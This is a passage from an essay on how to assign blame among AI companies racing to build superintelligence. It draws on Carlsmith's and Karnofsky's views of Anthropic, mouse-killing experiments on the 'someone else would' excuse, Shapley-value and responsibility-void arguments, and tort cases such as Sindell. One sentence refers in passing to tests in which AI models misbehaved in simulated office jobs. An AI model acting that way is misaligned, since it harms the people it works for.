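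He also denies that medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. He thinks "the only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it, but he doesn't accept every such appeal. For example, he considers wanting to be part of the action a bad reason to build something that others will build anyway. He writes that nobody in a wiser and better coordinated world would allow any of these companies to go ahead.

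Carlsmith nevertheless doesn't think that Anthropic should shut down alone. He thinks a leading developer can study the most capable models, publish evidence of dangerous behavior, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He expects these benefits to outweigh the pressure that Anthropic adds to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this thought experiment can mislead.

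Carlsmith's argument therefore combines the claim that things would be worse without Anthropic with a willingness to see everyone stop. It depends heavily on whether Anthropic would do the right thing when that was expensive, and he is wary of any argument that relies on the company badly harming its own business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. That is a serious gap in the defence, because a careful developer is likely to matter most when doing the right thing is expensive.

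Carlsmith planned to accept shares in Anthropic, at least at first, and acknowledged that they might distort his judgement. One critic complained that he had passed over the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and its rivals together. Glover similarly argues that a scientist who refuses a weapons job is then free to oppose the research. The critic's objection is stronger against Carlsmith's choice of employer than against the company's existence, because a treaty campaign wouldn't need everyone at Anthropic to leave.

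### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

A familiar reply to the replacement defence is to ask what would happen if everyone acted on it. Glover didn't think this helped, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. He followed the philosopher David Lyons in holding that a full description must include what other people are doing. The question is then what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job that an equally able scientist would otherwise take, and nothing would change. If we leave out other people's behavior, the test can lead to disaster. A country might decide to disarm because everyone should, and its armed enemies might then destroy it.

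Some decision theorists argue that if two developers reason in much the same way, neither should treat the other's decision as fixed. Each should choose as if it were choosing for both, because reasoning that persuades one to stop will probably persuade the other.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between the developers' decisions. In the earlier example, two developers create a 30 percent risk if both rush, 5 percent if both slow down, and 32 percent if only one slows down. Suppose that if one of them, A, slows down, the other will slow down with probability p, and that if A rushes, the other will certainly rush. If A slows down, the expected risk is 5p + 32(1 − p), or 32 − 27p percent. This is below 30 percent whenever p is more than about 7 percent, so even a weak correlation is a good reason to slow down.

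Carlsmith replies that some developers, and some companies that might join them, apparently intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the way the argument requires. Adding such a racer to the example changes the result a great deal. Suppose the risk now falls only to 28 percent when both of the other developers slow down, and is still 32 percent when just one does. A should then slow down only if p is more than 50 percent. If the committed racer is dangerous enough, slowing down may not help at all.

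Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a stronger claim when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He agreed that in cases such as littering, we should ask what would happen if everyone like us did the same. But he said AI is different because too many of the people building it don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not care about them. He expected that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would celebrate and find it easier to recruit. He thought that even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the result would be worse overall.

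Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as he pointed out, so his view of the company isn't independent. His claim about its rivals also looks weaker than it did in 2025. The employees who asked for government help with pacing in July 2026 included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It would be surprising for people that senior to sign if their companies were full of people committed to racing. But their signatures don't bind their companies, and a few companies that refuse to stop may be enough to keep the race going.

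Critics also dispute the prediction that nobody would follow Anthropic out of the race. Closing a business worth billions for fear of human extinction would be almost unprecedented, and it might frighten the public, governments and perhaps employees at other developers. Karnofsky has said that the effect of a pause is a hard political judgement, since the world might take the warning seriously or might laugh and carry on. Nobody has tried it, so neither side has much evidence. A developer that defends itself by claiming that stopping would achieve nothing is therefore relying on a guess that suits its own interests.

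### When every developer cites the others

Developer A says that it has to continue because B and C will. B and C each say the same about the other two developers. Each prediction is correct, but only because the other two acted on the same excuse.

Falk and colleagues give corruption as an example. Someone who wants an illegal permit needs to find only one official who will take a bribe. An honest official who assumes that a colleague will take it may see no point in refusing. Because bribes are secret, honest officials can't prove their honesty, and everyone has reason to expect their colleagues to take bribes. A department could become thoroughly corrupt this way, even if most of its members would have preferred an honest one.

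Despite the circularity, A may be right that B and C will go ahead, and noticing that their excuse depends on its own won't let A stop them. The objection is that A treats the race as fixed when the three of them could change it together. This applies most clearly to a developer that says it would stop if the others did, because it has itself described how they could all stop.

To see how far the excuse is circular, we can ask what danger would remain if every developer that relied on it stopped. Suppose five developers, A to E, together create a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. D and E would race regardless, and alone would create a 22 percent risk. A, B and C continue only because everyone else does, and if just one of them stopped, the risk would be 29.5 percent. Each of the three can truthfully say that it adds only half a percentage point. But if all three stopped, the risk would fall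 by 8 points, and those 8 points exist only because the three excuse one another.

A can fairly point to D and E to explain why it can't bring the risk below 22 percent, but they don't explain the other 8 percentage points. For those, A needs a reason why it couldn't reach an agreement with B and C, and it has none if it never tried. A also can't treat D and E as given if it helped draw them into the race.

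So Carlsmith and Karnofsky are right that committed racers make a difference, because if there are some, the replacement defence is not wholly circular. But their existence doesn't excuse everyone else for all the danger, as it would if their share of it could never change. Unlike the officials, developers also have a way out, because they can publish what they are doing and let inspectors check it.

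### Experiments on the excuse

Experiments can show how readily people act on the replacement defence, but they can't settle whether it is a good one, because that is partly a moral question.

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. About 46 percent of those who decided alone let the mouse die for €10. Others could bargain as buyers and sellers over up to €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 72 percent of sellers who faced a single buyer were willing to give up the mouse. In a market of seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent accepted its death for €10 or less. When the experimenters used coupons instead of mice, the differences were small.

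Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but this is weaker evidence about the replacement excuse than it looks. The larger market was the only one where another seller could step in when one refused, and the figure there was just four points higher. Prices fell sharply in that market, but competition can lower prices without changing anyone's values.

Their broader conclusion is also disputed. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called it unfounded and argued that the results pointed the other way. People who decided alone did so only once, while those in the markets had repeated chances to trade. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir had both groups decide repeatedly, the difference between them disappeared.

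Falk and colleagues tested the excuse more directly. They had 124 people each decide alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die, and 46.0 percent took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others were choosing. Anyone who took the money got €10, but if even one of the eight took it, all eight of the group's mice died. Of these people, 58.6 percent took the money. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if deciding in a group had no effect.

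All the mice in every group died, compared with 46 percent when people decided alone. Most of that increase came from the rule that one person's choice was enough to kill the group's mice, rather than from a change in people's behavior. When alone, 54 percent of people refused. If each of eight people refused at that rate, all eight would refuse less than 1 percent of the time, so nearly all the groups would have killed their mice even if nobody had made excuses. Likewise, when one careless developer is enough to cause an AI disaster, adding developers raises the risk even if none of them becomes less careful.

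The economists also worked out when someone who cares only about consequences should take the money. Let the value of €10 to this person be 1, let c be how bad they consider the eight deaths on the same scale, and let b be the chance that the other seven all refuse. Taking the money is worth 1 − c. Refusing is worth −(1 − b)c, because the mice still die unless everyone else refuses too. So taking the money is at least as good whenever c is no more than 1/b. A person who is certain to decide the outcome will take the money only if they value the mice's lives at less than €10, but if their chance of deciding it is 10 percent, they will take the money unless they value the lives at more than €100.

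People's answers fitted this reasoning. Those who thought they were more likely to decide the outcome were much less willing to take the money. They gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. In a similar experiment with donations, though, observers with nothing at stake made very similar estimates. On average, people greatly overestimated their chance of deciding the outcome. Half put the chance that all seven others had refused above about 10 percent. At the actual rate of refusal, it was about 0.2 percent. Better information would probably have led more people to take the money. The economists estimated that about 14 percent would refuse however little difference refusing made.

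In the donation experiment, people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that supports children with cancer. Again, people in groups took the money more often than those who decided alone. The second time they played, people in groups took it even more often, while those who decided alone gave about as much as before. In another version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, almost nobody after them chose the donation.

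Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied people who could turn down a profitable but unethical deal, knowing that a competitor might accept it instead. Their results were consistent with a clear social norm limiting the use of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, they had stated more firmly that people used the excuse only when no social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Ziegler and colleagues later found the opposite in an experimental market, where moral behavior collapsed completely even though people agreed with a norm against using the excuse.

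Companies differ from these volunteers in ways that could make the excuse either more or less tempting. Most of the people in the mouse experiment were students who made one anonymous choice for €10. A developer makes many decisions over several years, has far more money at stake, and can watch what its rivals do. The donation experiment suggests that people become more selfish with experience and when they see others act selfishly. But a developer's choices are much more public, and a catastrophe could kill its own staff. Developers can also negotiate with their rivals, which nobody in the groups of eight could do.

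The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died even without the experiment. The participants learned this only afterward, so those who took the money can't use it to excuse their choice. A developer that never seriously examined whether someone else would take its place is in much the same position, even if it later turns out that a rival would have.

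## Whether blame is divided, whole for each, or set by contribution

When a developer can't excuse itself by saying that another would have taken its place, a judge still has to decide how much of the danger to blame on it. The judge could divide the blame equally among the developers, blame each of them for the whole danger, or blame each for its marginal contribution. A fourth rule, the *Shapley value*, comes from the mathematics of dividing joint costs. Like the third rule, it starts from what each developer adds to the risk, but its shares always sum to the total.

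### The rules applied to the same four examples

A developer's marginal contribution is the risk it adds when all the others are already at work. If it had started earlier, it might have added more or less. Its Shapley value is the average risk it adds across every order in which the developers could have joined the race.

The three independent developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the first to join adds 10 percentage points of risk, the second adds 9 and the third adds 8.1. A developer's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of joining, which here is about 9.03 points. If three developers instead share a flaw that creates a 30 percent risk, the first adds 30 points and the other two add nothing, so each has a value of 10. In the rivalry, the first of the two developers adds 5 points and the second adds 25, so each has a value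 of 15.

The safer entrant adds 5 points if it comes first and removes 3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 1. The established rival adds 30 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, so its value is 26.

| Example | Total risk (%) | Equal division | Full blame | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources, each of three | 27.1 | 9.03 | 27.1 | 8.1 | 9.03 |
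| Shared flaw, each of three | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Rivalry, each of two | 30 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Safer entrant: the newcomer | 27 | 13.5 | 27 | −3 | 1 |
| Safer entrant: the established rival | 27 | 13.5 | 27 | 22 | 26 |

Shapley values add up to the total because what the developers add sums to the total in every order. Two developers with the same effects get the same value, and one that adds nothing in any order gets zero. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these conditions and also makes a company's share of two combined bills equal its share of the first plus its share of the second. This is a good reason to use it for something that has to be divided, such as a bill, but it doesn't show that blame has to be divided.

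When all the developers are alike, the Shapley value gives the same result as equal division, so each developer's share also shrinks as more of them join. If ten developers shared the flaw, each would have a value of 3 instead of 10. The two rules can give different results when the developers differ. Equal division would assign 13.5 points to the careful newcomer, the same as to its far more dangerous rival.

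The marginal figure measures how much the risk would change if one developer withdrew, and the Shapley value generally doesn't. With the shared flaw, the Shapley value is 10 points, but no single developer's withdrawal would reduce the risk by that much. In the rivalry, the risk would fall by 25 points if either developer left, although each has a Shapley value of only 15.

The newcomer's value of 1 is odder, because its entry made the public 3 points safer. The value is positive because half of the calculation uses an order that never happened, in which the newcomer started first. Averaging over all the orders is fair if the real order was accidental or is unknown. But a judge may think the company that first skipped its safety tests deserves more blame than those that followed, and the Shapley value doesn't account for who went first.

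### A second culprit does not halve the first one's blame

Equal division and the Shapley value both treat blame as a fixed amount to hand out. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this idea in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). He thought talk of sharing responsibility misleads people into supposing that each person is less responsible when others are also responsible.

Suppose two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The first has the same intention and fires the same shot as he would have alone. If blame were divided between them, he would be half as guilty because of someone he didn't know existed, and with ten assassins he would be guilty of only a tenth of a murder.

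This argument rests on the principle that a person's responsibility depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them. Other people can change those facts. If someone secretly drugs a driver, the driver may deserve no blame for the crash that follows, because he couldn't control the car. His blame would be the same if a virus had affected him in the same way, so the reason can't be that the person who drugged him has taken his share. Similarly, a rival might reduce a developer's blame by hiding evidence of a flaw in a method they both use, or by leaving the developer with only bad alternatives, but not simply by using the same method.

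If two assassins kill one man, both are murderers, though we count only one death. In the same way, five developers can each be to blame for all of one catastrophe without our counting its victims five times. This answers the double-counting objection, which is the best argument for the view that blame shrinks with the number of developers.

Even so, the comparison with the assassins supports full blame only for a danger the developer contributes to, not for all the risk in the industry. When three developers are independent sources of risk, A does nothing to produce the danger from B or C, so assigning A the table's 27.1 points would blame it for other companies' failures. Under the narrower rule, A is to blame for its own 10 points, each developer with the shared flaw for all 30, and the careful newcomer for the 5 points of risk from its own model.

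Full blame also fits poorly when each person does a separate amount of harm. Each of Glover's hundred bandits took a hundred beans, the equivalent of one lunch. If every bandit were fully to blame for every empty bowl, each would be guilty of stealing a hundred lunches. It seems better to blame each for the hundred beans he took, unless they planned the raid together. These amounts add up to the total only because each bandit took different beans.

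### Whether a larger contribution deserves more blame

If the amount of harm matters for the bandits, perhaps blame should always depend on how much a person contributed. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein uses the name Proportionality for the principle that an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to its actual causal contribution. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) defends a similar rule for compensation, under which a defendant is liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. Courts usually hold a defendant liable for all of a loss or for none of it.

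Bernstein shows how hard it is to say how responsible each person is for a joint harm. In one of her cases, two assassins shoot a victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. The assassins don't know he is hardy, and they act exactly as they do in the first case. It is unclear whether each assassin is more responsible for the death of the ordinary victim or of the hardy one.

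Each assassin seems to have done the whole job of killing the ordinary victim but only part of the job of killing the hardy one, just as two friends who lift a heavy dictionary together each do part of the lifting. But either assassin could have saved the hardy victim by not shooting, though not the ordinary one. Bernstein supports this second view with the example of five soldiers who must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. Four press and one refuses, so the children live. The soldier who refused seems to be a hero, and it would be strange to say that he prevented only a fifth of the attack.

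Bernstein concludes that "more of a cause" can mean either that someone did more to produce an outcome or that the outcome depended more on them, and she doesn't choose between the two views. Either way, luck affects the answer, because the assassins couldn't know how hardy their victim was. She calls this *proportionality luck*. It would affect developers too, because a rival might secretly adopt the same flawed method. Bernstein sets aside intentions and duties to study causation alone, but these are central to culpability and are the same in her two cases.

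She also argues that the leading theories of causation don't provide the proportions needed for moral judgement. One theory treats causation as a transfer of energy, but a soldier who dances on a launch button transfers more energy than one who merely presses it and isn't more responsible for the launch. The but-for test can't provide proportions either, because it gives only a yes or a no.

Another of Bernstein's examples shows how much the measures can differ. Joe's rent is $800. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each. Nobody repays him, and he becomes homeless. She thinks the friends who owed $500 are more responsible. On the but-for test, no friend is a cause, because no single repayment would have covered the rent. Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k+1) measure gives all four friends 1/2, because each one's repayment would have been decisive if one suitable other friend had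 also paid. The Shapley value is 1/3 for each larger debtor and 1/6 for each smaller one. This matches Bernstein's ranking, but it makes the larger debtors twice as responsible for owing two-thirds more.

Sartorio's example in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* is a bean dish. The cook uses black beans, though any other beans would do, and a little cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributes more, and she concludes that causal contributions have no degrees. A similar question arises when comparing a large developer that others could easily replace with a small company that owns an irreplaceable technique.

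In *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs defend Proportionality and argue that we should measure a cause by how close it comes to being sufficient. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply to Sartorio differently, arguing that degrees of causation can be useful even without a single correct way to measure them. For example, scientists who face more than a hundred causes of obesity need some way to decide which matter most. But they agree with Sartorio that these degrees can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

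Their position seems the most reasonable for judging developers. In the shared-flaw example, each developer's use of the method is sufficient for the danger but not necessary. Each developer therefore contributes fully if contribution means closeness to sufficiency, but contributes nothing if it means closeness to necessity. So we can't use the principle that blame follows contribution to decide whether each developer is to blame for all 30 points or for none.

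The size of each contribution still matters when the contributions are quantities of the same thing. If one company puts 80 percent of the pollution into a river and another puts in 20 percent, and the damage is proportional to the pollution, the first has done four times as much damage. A judge can say this without a general theory of degrees of causation. But a developer's contribution to a race can seldom be measured this way.

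### Dangers for which a rule blames nobody

If each of the three developers with the shared flaw is to blame for only its marginal contribution, nobody is to blame for a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. This is a *responsibility void*, a bad joint outcome for which no participant is responsible under a given rule. The marginal rule also leaves 2.8 percentage points of the risk unassigned in the case of the independent sources, and 8 points in the case of the safer entrant and its rival. Equal division, full blame and the Shapley value leave nothing unassigned.

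In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) illustrate voids, cases where no one is responsible, with two factories beside a river where 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. They count a factory as responsible if the fish die and it could have guaranteed their survival whatever the other factory did. If the factories have 20 and 10 kilograms and both dump everything, only the first is responsible, because only the first could have saved the fish by itself. If they have 10 kilograms each, both are responsible. If they have 20 kilograms each and decide at the same time, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival.

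This definition has a strange result when only one of the factories with 20 kilograms dumps its waste. That waste alone kills the fish, yet the factory isn't responsible, because the other factory *might* have dumped too. Even under the but-for test, this factory would be the cause. A developer that alone released a dangerous model could likewise avoid responsibility merely because a rival might have released one. The void therefore results partly from a very demanding definition and is no evidence that the polluter is innocent.

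Jiang and Naumov shrink the void by having the factories decide in turn. If factory A holds back and B knows this, B can guarantee that the fish live, so B is responsible if it dumps. (Right-of-way rules similarly help identify who is responsible for a collision.) But if A dumps first, the fish will die whatever B does, and the void remains.

To fill this void, Jiang and Naumov introduce *second-order responsibility*, or responsibility for nobody being responsible. If A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death. By dumping, A made sure that nobody would be responsible. Adding a third factory can create a void at the second level too, which third-order responsibility fills. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once in a known order, at least one is responsible at some level no higher than n.

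This idea is relevant to AI companies. Suppose the first company to use a dangerous method lets anyone download the resulting model. No later company can then prevent the danger by holding back. It seems fair to blame the first company partly for taking that choice away from everyone else. But the proof's low limit on the number of levels applies only to agents that act once, and developers make many decisions over several years.

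Filling a void also doesn't ensure that everyone who deserves blame gets it. If A dumps its 20 kilograms and B then knowingly dumps another 20, only A has second-order responsibility. B isn't responsible at either level, although its waste would have been enough to kill the fish. Jiang and Naumov describe *group responsibility* as the main alternative. It assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, much as Parfit's rule does. They worry that this spreads responsibility among the members and lets each blame the others, but that worry is weaker if every member can be fully to blame.

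Responsibility voids may be hard to avoid when groups decide things together. If a committee votes on each requirement for a job separately, a candidate can win a majority on every one even though each member thinks the candidate fails some requirement. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied procedures of this kind with a less demanding test, under which a member is responsible for not taking the most effective available action to prevent the outcome. According to Jiang and Naumov's summary of Braham and van Hees's 2018 result, a procedure with no voids and no "fragmentation" of responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision. The theorem concerns committees, and rival AI companies don't vote on how fast to race, but it suggests that a void can come from the way choices combine, even if everyone knows exactly who did what.

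### Rules that assign more than the total

In the rivalry, the total risk is 30 points, but the marginal rule assigns 50 and full blame assigns 60. This mismatch would be a fault in a rule for compensation. Suppose each developer had to pay $1 billion into a victims' fund for every point assigned to it, and the fund needed $30 billion. The marginal rule would collect $20 billion too much from the two rivals. It would collect nothing from three developers with a shared flaw that created an equally large danger.

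The blame assigned to each company can add up to more than the total, because blame doesn't have to balance. Several companies could then suffer far more criticism and punishment than the harm warrants, which may be a good reason to limit punishment. But it doesn't show that any of them behaved better than it would have seemed to if it had acted alone.

A void is a more serious problem, though it isn't always an error. If none of the three developers could have discovered the shared flaw, perhaps nobody deserves blame for it, as with an unforeseeable accident. But if all three knew about the flaw and could have used another method, a rule that clears them all is wrong about each of them.

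### How people divide responsibility in experiments

People don't consistently follow any of the four rules. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun reported in 2011 that when two people were involved in an outcome, the shares of responsibility others assigned them tended to total 100 percent, but with more than two people they usually didn't. An experimenter can make the shares total 100 percent by telling people to distribute a fixed number of points. In *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, for instance, Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco asked group members to apportion responsibility for an outcome among themselves, which presupposed that there was one total to divide.

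When people estimate their own part in a group's work, their claims routinely sum to more than 100 percent, and the excess is larger in larger groups. *Many hands make overlooked work*, by Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, explains this partly by people's tendency to focus on their own contributions. The paper, which studied academic co-authors among others, treats 100 percent as a logical limit. That is right for a group's output, since four co-authors can't write more than the whole article, but it doesn't follow that blame has the same limit.

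Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, tested how people assign responsibility when individual errors combine in different ways. Each of 69 participants played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In each round, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw everyone's answers, learned whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

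Each participant played under one of three randomly assigned rules for losing a round. Under the first, a team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if any one player was wrong by more than 2, much as one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Under the third, it lost only if nobody gave the exact answer.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three models. One matched responsibility to the size of a player's error. Another used the but-for test and gave a player full responsibility or none. The third was Chockler and Halpern's measure. Suppose John was wrong by 4 under the second rule, Toby was wrong by 3, and the other two were close enough. Correcting either man's answer alone would not have saved the team. The error model gives John 4 and Toby 3, the but-for model gives both 0, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives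 each 5 out of 10.

Chockler and Halpern's measure fitted best. Its median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for model and 0.42 for the error model. It was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and the error model was best for the other 17. People therefore seldom cleared a player just because someone else's mistake would have been enough to lose the round. But they seemed to give more responsibility for larger errors than the measure predicts, so Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggested that a weighted version might fit better.

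These correlations measure how well a model matches the pattern of someone's ratings but not their level. If a participant had doubled every responsibility rating, the correlation would be the same. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people think two culprits deserve half the blame each. It also concerned honest mistakes in counting triangles, for which few people would deserve any moral blame.

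Later experiments found that blame also depends on how the other players do. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reported that people blame a player more when a teammate whose success was also needed succeeds than when a teammate who could have served as a substitute succeeds.

Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) came closer to the question of blame in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*. They asked 1,002 people how much punishment a character deserved for causing a death, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one story, Stacey notices that a climbing harness is faulty, straps Kate into it anyway and asks her to go first, and Kate falls to her death. Other participants read a version in which three friends do this together. Participants gave less punishment to a group member than to someone who acted alone, whether the death was intentional or accidental.

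But when an attempt to kill failed, acting in a group made no significant difference to the punishment. Keshmirian and colleagues infer that people punish group members less because they think each member did less to cause the death, and that they see the members' intentions as no less bad. We are judging developers for exposing people to a danger before any catastrophe has happened, so the failed attempts may be the better comparison, and they give little support to the view that a developer's blame shrinks when others join. The comparison is imperfect because the characters acted together and wanted to kill someone, while AI developers compete and presumably don't want to kill anyone.

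### Why these results don't settle what people deserve

Zimmerman's argument relies on the intuition that the second assassin leaves the first one's guilt unchanged. The experiments are relevant because they can show whether other people share such an intuition and how stable it is. But a popular judgement may still be mistaken. People's judgements about shares also aren't consistent enough to form one rule, since it would be hard to explain why responsibility must total 100 percent for two people but not for three.

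Some of the patterns also depend on things that seem to have little to do with blame. Illari and colleagues describe experiments in which someone wins a prize only by rolling a six and tossing heads. People rate the six as more of a cause than the heads because it was less likely. If either is enough to win and both happen, they rate the heads higher. Judging causes by how likely they were may be a sensible way to explain a surprising event, but a developer shouldn't deserve more or less blame just because its recklessness was unusual.

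People may also be answering different questions when they rate "responsibility". In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg discuss a 2012 council election in Walton, Kentucky, that ended in a tie at 669 votes each. One candidate's wife hadn't voted. She had woken from a rest between work and classes ten minutes before the polls closed, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her. Someone who rates her highly responsible may mean only that her vote would have changed the result, so an average of such ratings wouldn't show how much blame she deserves.

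### A rule for each purpose

The best starting point is that each developer can be fully to blame for any danger it contributes to. But if several developers each do a separate and measurable amount of damage, a judge should blame each for its own amount. The number of developers should affect one developer's blame only by changing what that developer knew, what it could have done or what its conduct would achieve. The size of a danger also does not determine how much blame a developer deserves for it. Two developers may contribute to the same 30-point danger, but if only one had good evidence of the flaw, it may deserve far more blame.

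Compensation payments should add up to the loss, so it makes sense to divide the loss among the companies in some way. The Shapley value is attractive if people can agree on how dangerous each combination of developers would have been, but they seldom can. Equal division is simpler, but it treats careful and reckless companies alike. Courts have sometimes divided losses by market share, which is much easier to measure. A company's share of the compensation doesn't need to match its blame, since a company that pays a third may still be fully to blame for the harm.

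To decide what to do next, a developer needs to know its marginal contribution, including its effect on rivals. Suppose one company in the rivalry is already at work, and another expects to gain $20 billion by joining. If each percentage point of risk represents $1 billion of expected harm to the public, the 25 points added by joining amount to $25 billion of harm. A $25 billion charge would deter the second company, but if it had to pay only its Shapley value of $15 billion, it would still profit from joining, even though the public would lose more than the company gained.

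When several developers could act together, the relevant figure is how much risk the whole group would add or remove. A government that could stop all three developers with the shared flaw should base its decision on the 30 points of risk that stopping all of them would remove.

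## How courts treat harms that several firms produced together

Courts had to choose between rules like these long before anyone built an AI model. People could trace many corporate harms to one company, as they could trace Lilly Gray's death to Ford. But other victims could show only that one of several companies had injured them, or that all of the companies had added to the danger. Judges couldn't leave these cases undecided, because the victims would then bear the whole loss.

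### Two careless hunters

On November 20, 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Summers told them to be careful and to keep in line. He walked up a hill in full view of the other two. Tice flushed a bird, which flew up between them and Summers. Both men fired toward Summers from 75 yards away, and one pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip.

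In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward Summers, and a shot from one of them hit his eye. Both had used 12-gauge shotguns loaded with the same size of shot, so nobody could tell who had hit him. A claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant probably caused the injury, but here the chance was about even for each man. Because both had been careless, the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof, requiring each hunter to show that the shot wasn't his. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage, and they could work out between themselves how to divide the payment.

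The judges reasoned mainly that if one hunter could escape liability by pointing to the other, the other could do the same and Summers would get nothing. The but-for test has the same fault when developers share a flaw and the test clears all of them. The hunters' case is harder in one respect, because one of them didn't hit Summers's eye. The court held him liable anyway because he had been just as careless as the man who did.

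### Market share and the DES daughters

For about thirty years, American drug companies sold DES, a synthetic estrogen, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more. About 200 companies had made the drug, and when Judith Sindell developed a tumor, nobody could find out whose pills her mother had taken.

The rule from the hunting case didn't fit Sindell's because both hunters had been in court, while her appeal involved only five drug companies, and possibly none of them had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to let her case proceed under a new rule. If she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe its market share of the damages unless it could prove that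 it hadn't made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

Sindell asked for $1 million in compensation. Suppose she won all of it from five companies with 40, 25, 10, 10 and 5 percent of the market. They would pay $400,000, $250,000, $100,000, $100,000 and $50,000. That comes to $900,000, and Sindell would have to bear the remaining $100,000 herself. (In a later DES case, the Supreme Court of California confirmed that the companies in court don't have to cover the shares of those that are absent.)

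The smallest of these companies would pay $50,000 even though there was a 95 percent chance that it had nothing to do with her injury. Justice Richardson objected to this in his dissent. The majority answered that each company's liability would roughly match the damage its own pills had done. In a thousand such claims, for example, the smallest company's pills would have caused about 50 of the injuries, which cost $50 million in total. The company would pay 5 percent of each claim, which also adds up to $50 million, though most of the money would go to women its pills hadn't hurt.

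Market-share liability doesn't transfer well to AI. Every company made DES to the same formula, so each company's sales were a fair measure of the danger it created. AI models differ much more, as the tests of misbehavior in simulated office jobs showed, and a company with few customers might have the most dangerous model. Market-share payments also match the damage each company caused only over many claims. A catastrophe might happen only once, and a company with 5 percent of the market would then pay 5 percent of the loss whether or not it had caused it.

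### When imitation becomes a joint act

Sindell's lawyers also made two arguments that fit the AI race more closely, though the court rejected both. The first was that the drug companies had acted together, because they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The judges replied that companies in every industry do this. The companies would have been liable for acting together only if they had at least a tacit understanding that they would test the drug badly, or had knowingly helped one another do so.

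The judges contrasted the drug companies with drag racers. Courts have made a driver who hit nobody pay for an injury caused by the driver he was racing, because he took part in the race and encouraged the other driver. AI developers, like the drug companies, have no agreement to be careless, but each one's speed gives the others a reason to go faster, as in a drag race. A lawyer who relied on the drag-race cases would probably have to show that a developer knew its rivals were behaving wrongfully and substantially encouraged them, and launching a better product may not be enough to show that.

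The other argument came from a 1972 case about blasting caps that had injured 13 children in 12 explosions. Six manufacturers made up almost the whole American industry. None of them put warnings on individual caps, and they had left some of their safety work to a trade association. A federal court reasoned that the six had jointly controlled the risk. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, each manufacturer would have to prove that it hadn't.

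The California judges refused to extend this rule to the 200 drug companies that made DES, partly because the government had set many of the standards those companies followed. The 1972 court had warned that a rule that was fair for five or ten producers might be unfair for a large, scattered industry. Judged by the number of producers, the rule would suit AI better than DES, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But each company sets its own tests and release dates, so a court might not find that they jointly control the risk.

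### Asbestos and liability for adding to a risk

British judges considered the cases of Arthur Fairchild and several other workers who had breathed asbestos dust while working for more than one careless employer. They developed mesothelioma, an almost always fatal cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs, and doctors couldn't tell which employer's dust had caused it. Under the ordinary test of causation, a worker exposed by two employers would lose against both, even though a worker exposed by only one could win compensation.

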